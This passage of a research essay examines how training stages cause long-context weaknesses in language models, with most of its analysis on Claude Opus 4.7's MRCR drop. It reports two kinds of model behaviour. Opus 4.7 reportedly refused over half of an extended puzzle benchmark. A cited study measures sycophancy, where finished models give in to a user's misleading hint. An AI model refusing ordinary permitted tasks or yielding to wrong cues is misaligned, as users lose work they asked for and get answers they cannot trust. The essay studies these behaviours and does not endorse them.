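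Even a sound probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Mixing Matters* (2026) could decode the position of the evidence from the internal states of two model families whose accuracy varied with position in different ways. When a probe fails, the information may be missing or in a form that a linear probe can't read, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes.

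The best example of tracing a behaviour to a training stage comes from outside long-context research. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied models that answer a question correctly until the prompt contains a misleading hint, such as a user's wrong guess. In four of five model families, the base model followed the hints less than 4% as often as the finished model.

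The base models might still have represented the hints internally without acting on them. To check, the researchers gave each base model the same prompts as its finished version and used a probe to test whether its internal states distinguished the questions where the finished model gave in from those where it didn't. The questions where it gave in might just be harder, so they repeated the test without the hints. The hints improved the probe's score by only 0.01 to 0.09, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the finished models, probes beat random directions by 0.20 to 0.31.

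They then changed the finished models' internal states in the direction the probe had found. This corrected 7 to 20% of the errors, while a random change of the same size corrected under 5%. The direction therefore affects the answers, although most of the errors remained. In OLMo 2's published checkpoints, the change happened during SFT. The model gave in on 5.3% of the questions before that stage and 57.7% after it, and the later stages changed the probe results very little.

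The fifth family, Qwen 2.5, was an exception, since its base model gave in even more often than the finished one. Gupta and colleagues note that Alibaba had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pre-training text and write some of it, but they couldn't test whether this was the reason. A "base" model may therefore already reflect another model's post-training, which makes any comparison between base and finished models harder to interpret.

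The same method would work for long inputs with the roles reversed. An experimenter would collect questions that the base model answers correctly and the finished model doesn't, then train a probe to find the right answer in the finished model's internal states. The control would be the same document without the key passage. If the probe worked only when the passage was present, and shifting the model's internal state in the direction the probe found corrected its answers, the ability would be present but unused.

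This would be easiest for models that answer immediately. Gupta and colleagues studied single-letter answers. In a pilot with written reasoning, the direction was much weaker and mostly different. The largest gaps in LEAPS are in models that reason at length.

### Retraining and merging

If a small amount of training restores an ability, the model probably hadn't lost all of it. This inference is strongest when the new data couldn't have taught the skill. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the post-trained Qwen3-8B did worse on reasoning puzzles than its base model, but fine-tuning on unrelated material raised its score from 47.4 to 53.9. That material is unlikely to have taught the model to solve the puzzles, so the post-trained model probably still had some of the skill but wasn't using it.

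Retraining on long documents is harder to interpret. Nemotron 3.5 Super recovered its million-token RULER score with about 9 billion tokens of long-context data. That is more than the 5 billion Gao and colleagues used to extend a smaller model from 8K to 64K, so Nemotron may have relearned part of the skill. A useful control would be to train a model that never had the ability on the same data. If Nemotron learned much faster than that model, it must have kept some of the ability.

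A partial recovery is even weaker evidence of whether the ability is gone. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) found that models trained to do research on the web generally scored lower on long-context tests than the models they started from. Standard reinforcement learning on research tasks recovered only part of the loss. The rest of the ability may be gone, or this may have been the wrong kind of training to bring it back. A different training method raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score above its starting point, but it may have taught the model something new rather than restored an old ability.

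Merging is quicker than retraining, and it worked for SmolLM3, but it isn't reliable. Harmon and colleagues averaged three post-trained models with their bases. Adding even a small share of the base made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but lost some knowledge. They suspect that the weights had moved too far apart, and note that successful merges often combine eight or more checkpoints. A failed merge therefore doesn't show that an ability is gone.

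A successful merge doesn't show that the finished model had kept the ability, because merging brings back some of the old weights and the recovered ability may come from them. The same problem arises when Zhou and colleagues restore the old query and key matrices. Without those matrices, the fine-tuned model might have been unable to access the distant text, whatever the prompt.

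## Why production models resist the experiment

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The new model was better at programming but far worse on MRCR, in which a model must reproduce one of several nearly identical items from a long conversation. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026), a developer's summary of the document Anthropic published with the model, gives these scores for the version with eight such items:

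| Length | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 256K | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| 1M | 78.3 | 32.2 |

Even if Anthropic used only 100 conversations at each length, the 95% margin of error on the difference at 256K would be about ±11 points, so a 33-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

The drop doesn't extend to every long-context task. GraphWalks fills the input with a network of nodes that have random names. The model must list either the nodes a given number of steps from a starting point or the "parents" of a node, meaning those that link directly to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the next model in the series, gives these scores, which penalize both missing and extra nodes:

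| GraphWalks task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following links, 256K | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| Following links, 1M | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| Finding parents, 256K | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Finding parents, 1M | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on three of the four. At 256K it found nearly all the parents, which could be anywhere in the input, so it had not lost access to distant text in general. Its weakness on MRCR must be narrower, such as trouble telling similar items apart or tracking their order. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, also quotes a user who shows every new model the same unpublished story and found Opus 4.7 the first to understand it consistently. That is one reader's opinion, and the story, at about 160 KB, is only about 40,000 tokens long.

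According to Latent.Space's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic responded to criticism of the MRCR scores by saying that the company was phasing the test out. Cherny argued that MRCR puts too much weight on tricks with stacked distractors, and that GraphWalks is a better guide to applied reasoning. Cherny's figures for GraphWalks, a rise from 38.7% to 58.6%, are the averages of the two link-following scores in the table. Few people ask for the sixth of eight almost identical poems, but a programming assistant faces a similar problem when it has to tell the current version of a file from several older ones.

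Anthropic's later documents don't show whether the weakness lasted. The one for Opus 4.8, from May 2026, has no MRCR section. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes only ProgramBench, not MRCR or GraphWalks. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one session of up to a million tokens and 93% after five, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8. Those scores depend heavily on programming skill, so they are weak evidence of how either model would do on MRCR. Yen and colleagues found nearly perfect recall in Opus 4.8 at 512K tokens, but they used recall tests other than MRCR.

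### Five possible causes

Several things changed between the two models at once. In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and a change in how much the model thinks before it answers. thezvi adds that the date at which the model's knowledge ends moved from May 2025 to the end of January 2026. Outsiders can test some of the possible causes through the API, the paid service that lets programmers send inputs to the finished model:

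| Possible cause | Public evidence | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| New tokenizer | The same text becomes 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens | Partly, by matching inputs on token count |
| Different thinking settings | Opus 4.7 has no fixed thinking budget | Yes, by varying the settings of both models |
| Different training text | A later knowledge cutoff | No |
| Different reinforcement learning | Reports of refusals on puzzle-like tests | Only whether refusals explain the score |
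| Different base model | Outsiders disagree | No |

The longer token count probably matters little at 256K. If the benchmark's lengths come from another tokenizer, a conversation of 256K tokens could be 346K tokens long for Opus 4.7. But going from 256K to 1M, two doublings, lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 13.6 points. If each doubling lowered the score equally, a 35% increase would lower it by about 3 points. At 1M the new tokenizer could matter more, because some conversations might no longer fit in the window. A new tokenizer could also do harm that no API test would isolate. The network has to learn a vector for each new token, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much training it had for this.

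The thinking settings are a stronger candidate for explaining the gap. Opus 4.6 could run with a fixed budget of thinking tokens, whereas Opus 4.7 has only "adaptive" thinking, where the model sets the length of its own thinking. thezvi believes Opus 4.6 got its MRCR score with a very large fixed budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, Anthropic states that Opus 4.6 with 64K tokens of thinking is much better than Opus 4.7 at retrieving several items from a long context. If the 91.9 comes from that mode, the two models were tested in different modes, and their weights may account for only part of the gap.

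A change of settings can reverse the order of two models when the gap is small. On DeepSearchQA, which requires long web searches, Anthropic first reported 91.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic reran both with a million-token limit and without summarizing earlier context, Opus 4.6 scored 88.7 and Opus 4.7 scored 89.4. The MRCR gap is far larger, so this example shows only that the settings need checking.

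To check whether Opus 4.7 scores lower on MRCR because it thinks less, an outsider could run the test on Opus 4.6 with thinking off, in adaptive mode and with several fixed budgets, and on Opus 4.7 at each effort level. They would record the thinking tokens used for each answer and compare the models at equal amounts. If Opus 4.6 fell to about 60 when it thought as little as Opus 4.7, the difference in thinking would explain most of the drop. If Opus 4.6 stayed far ahead, something in Opus 4.7's weights would have to be worse for this task. At Anthropic's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, 100 conversations of 256K with 64K tokens of thinking each would cost about $290 per setting. But the comparison is possible only while the developer offers both models, and developers retire old ones.

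Even a clear result wouldn't fully separate the effects of the settings from those of the training, because in adaptive mode, post-training affects how long a model thinks about a given question. If Opus 4.7 thought too briefly about MRCR questions, the change of mode and the reinforcement learning would both be part of the explanation.

Refusals are another possible cause, and a tester could easily check for them. thezvi quotes Lech Mazur, who runs independent benchmarks, as finding that Opus 4.7 refused more than half the questions in an extended version of the New York Times word puzzle Connections. On the questions it answered, it still scored lower than Opus 4.6 (90.9% against 94.7%). Another commenter described the model as less engaged by pointless brainteasers and needle-in-a-haystack searches. A tester could count the MRCR replies that contain no attempt, then present the same task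 in a realistic context, such as finding the fourth draft of a contract clause. If the score recovered, the model would already have had the ability.

The wrong answers would also help narrow down the mechanism. A model that reproduces the fifth poem perfectly when asked for the fourth has confused their order, while one that garbles the fourth has a copying problem. But these errors wouldn't be enough to identify the training stage, since a short context extension, unsuitable SFT data or a change in the base model could all leave a model confusing similar items.

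Outsiders have only hints about the remaining causes. Latent.Space collected several guesses about the base model. Some people thought the new tokenizer meant a new base, while others thought Anthropic had continued training the old one or had partly distilled the model from Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. The later knowledge cutoff shows that Anthropic trained on newer text, but not which guess is right, because mid-training on an old base can also add recent knowledge. Anthropic also says it experimented with reducing the model's cybersecurity abilities during training, and any side effects on other skills are unknown.

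A drop as large as the 46 points Opus 4.7 lost on MRCR at a million tokens doesn't require a new base model, because a fairly short training stage can cause one. Nemotron 3.5 Super lost 47 points on RULER at the same length after only 25 billion tokens of mid-training. The tests differ, and the similarity between the two numbers is a coincidence.

### Faults outside training

Sometimes no training stage causes the failure. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic found three faults in the systems that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one that involved context length. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a million-token window that had not yet launched, which made the answers worse.

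At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one person could get bad responses throughout a conversation while another noticed nothing.

Ordinary benchmarks could easily miss such a fault. If misrouted requests scored 20 points lower on some test, the average would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. Even the larger drop is within the margin of error for a comparison on 500 questions. Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited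 which conversations engineers could look at.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. The servers may have used different position settings, which can affect short inputs as well as long ones. Anthropic also doesn't say whether these servers ran the same weights as the others. If their weights had further long-context training, that training could have contributed to the worse answers, but users would have received those answers only because of the routing error.

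Another of the three faults sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on details such as how many requests a chip was processing together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. A fault like this would be especially harmful in a test such as MRCR, where the model has to copy a long passage exactly.

In spring 2026, a different fault made Claude seem to forget. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tools, one of which removed earlier content from the context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated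 it on every later turn, leaving only the latest block of reasoning.

The bug removed the model's own reasoning but not the user's messages or files. Claude still had a record of its actions but not of the reasons for them, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. If a user sent a message during a task, the bug removed the reasoning for that task too. Users could not easily tell this bug from a model ignoring distant text. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

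The other two changes affected how the model worked, not what was in its context. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 16 April, the day Opus 4.7 came out, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

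Anthropic says that the memory bug and the changes to the default effort and length instruction didn't affect the API, so they can't explain the results of a test run directly through it. The memory bug was also gone before Opus 4.7 came out. But the three issues do make users' complaints from that spring poor evidence about training. For someone who moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in Claude Code in mid-April, the model, the default effort and the length instruction all changed within about ten days.

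Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the memory bug because two unrelated experiments interfered, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause, even with access to the code. Anyone investigating a long-context failure should therefore first save the exact input that reached the model. If the forgotten instruction is missing from that input, there is no reason to look at the training.

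### What a rerun would cost

The developer of a model can do what outsiders can't, which is to change one stage and train again. The cost depends mainly on how early the stage comes. Bertsch and colleagues used more than 170,000 GPU hours for OlmPool, whose 26 models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For an OlmPool model with 7 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, this gives about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Repeating that pre-training once, with different text, would take as much compute as 6,000 OlmPool models.

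Because scores vary between random seeds, the developer would also want several runs with each kind of text. No company is likely to spend that much to explain a weakness in a model that it will replace within months.

Testing a later stage takes far less compute than testing pre-training, because the developer has to redo only that stage and the ones after it. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, replacing the context extension would take 50 billion tokens, and repeating even the largest SFT run in the Olmo 3 family would take another 45 billion. The total is under 2% of the tokens in pre-training. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning would add to the compute, and the amount for reinforcement learning depends mostly on how much text the model has to generate. The compute required is therefore a good reason for not testing pre-training but a weaker one for not testing context extension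 or SFT.

Developers can also test some pre-training choices with less compute. Bertsch and colleagues could already see the gap between a good and a bad design when they extended the context after 140 billion tokens of pre-training. A developer could therefore copy an unfinished model, extend the copy's context and test it while there was still time to change the pre-training. The researchers compared designs, not pre-training text, so the method may work less well for text. It also measures only the base model, before post-training has had any effect.

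### Small models as substitutes

Researchers usually save compute by running the experiment on a small model, but the result can change with model size, as it did for the U-shaped curve in Llama-2 and the harm from long pre-training in OLMo.

A careful developer would repeat the experiment at several model sizes and look for a trend. Suppose, as an invented example, that replacing some SFT data adds 6 points to a long-context score at 1 billion parameters, 4 at 3 billion and 2 at 8 billion. In a model with several hundred billion parameters, the effect might settle at 1 point, disappear or turn negative. With a margin of error of 4 or 5 points on each result, there might be no trend at all.

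Besides having more parameters, a production model may have had much more reinforcement learning and may have a much longer context window than any small-scale copy. If a weakness appears only at 500,000 tokens, or only after months of reinforcement learning, even a well-designed small-scale experiment will miss it.

### Stages that run into each other

To measure the effect of one training stage, the developer has to remove or replace that stage and leave the others as they were. In current training recipes, it is often unclear what changing only one stage would mean.

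Alibaba, for example, used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pre-training text of Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. Anthropic likewise says that the training data of Opus 4.8 included synthetic data generated by other models. Post-training in one generation can then shape pre-training in the next. If θ<sub>n</sub> is the finished model of generation *n*, *W*<sub>n</sub> the text written by people, and *S*(θ<sub>n−1</sub>) the text that the previous model wrote, then

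$$\theta_n = \text{Post}\big(\text{Pre}(W_n \cup S(\theta_{n-1}))\big)$$

If a developer skips RLHF only for the new model, the synthetic text in its pre-training data stays the same. If RLHF had made the previous model write short, confident summaries of long documents, the new base model would still learn from those summaries. Skipping RLHF for both generations would change the pre-training text as well. Both comparisons measure a real effect of RLHF, but the two effects could differ in size or even have opposite signs.

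Using one model to teach another creates the same problem within a single model generation. DeepSeek trained the final version of V4 to imitate more than ten specialist models, so a long-context weakness might come from a stage of a specialist's training rather than the final model's own. If Opus 4.7 did learn partly from Mythos Preview, investigators might have to examine that model's training too.

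Merging makes it harder to say what a model would have been without a given stage. If Hugging Face repeated the SmolLM3 recipe without the reasoning stage, it could keep the 90% and 10% weighting of its final merge or search for the best weighting again, as it would when developing a model from scratch. Keeping the old weighting might make the reasoning stage look more or less harmful than it was.

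Developers may also repeat the same kind of training. In the smaller Apertus model, the first round of SFT lowered the RULER score at 262K and the second recovered most of the loss, leaving the score about 10 points lower than before SFT. A useful claim about the effect of SFT therefore has to specify the round, its data and what would have replaced it.

### Comparing checkpoints from one run

A laboratory that has saved checkpoints can learn a good deal by comparing them, without repeating any of the training. Checkpoints from the end of pre-training onwards share the same tokenizer and pre-training, so neither can explain a difference between them. Outsiders can't make this comparison if they have only the API, which gives access only to the finished model.

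For Opus 4.7, Anthropic could take a checkpoint from the end of context extension, one from after SFT and several from reinforcement learning. It could teach each of them the MRCR answer format with a few short conversations, so that the base model wouldn't get zero for answering in the wrong form. It would then test them all at 256K with the same limit on thinking. If the base model scored 90 and the score fell during reinforcement learning, that would be good evidence of when the damage happened. If the base model already scored 60, Anthropic would look for the cause in context extension, pre-training and the tokenizer.

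This would narrow five possible causes to one or two, and the laboratory would need only to run the models, with very little training. It would not measure the full stage effect, because an earlier choice might have left the model fragile and caused the score to fall during reinforcement learning, as the experiments on overtrained models suggest. It also would not show which part of the reinforcement learning was responsible.

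Anthropic appears to have the checkpoints. It says in both of its later documents that it saves checkpoints at various points in training, and for its risk assessments it tests several of them and looks at the trend. It took the ProgramBench scores of Opus 4.8 from a checkpoint slightly earlier than the released model. But its published long-context results don't include a series of scores from one training run, so either nobody ran MRCR on the checkpoints or Anthropic didn't publish the results. The Swiss Apertus team published its scores after every stage.

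### Open models with published checkpoints

Outsiders who want to run these experiments have to use open models. Olmo 3 is the best suited, because its published data, code and checkpoints let researchers rerun a late stage with one change. OlmPool offers 26 designs with checkpoints from before and after context extension. Gupta and colleagues used OLMo 2's checkpoints to find, without the developer's help, that the tendency to give in to misleading hints came from SFT.

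A model with no published checkpoints between the base and the finished version, such as Gemma 3, is much less useful for this.

Experiments on open models can show that a training stage is able to cause a certain failure, and under what conditions, but not that it did so in Opus 4.7, which may have a different design, far more reinforcement learning and data of a kind that no open project has. A result that holds across several open families, such as Olmo, Apertus and Nemotron, would be more convincing than a result from one, because it is less likely to depend on the details of a single training recipe.

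The open models are also currently too weak for the test that Opus 4.7 failed. The smaller Olmo 3, extended to 256K, scored only about 15% on MRCR, so its score couldn't fall by 33 points as Opus 4.7's did. A researcher could raise the starting score by using two items instead of eight, or shorter conversations. But confusing two items at 32K may not have the same cause as confusing eight at 256K, and checking that would take a stronger model whose developer has published its checkpoints.
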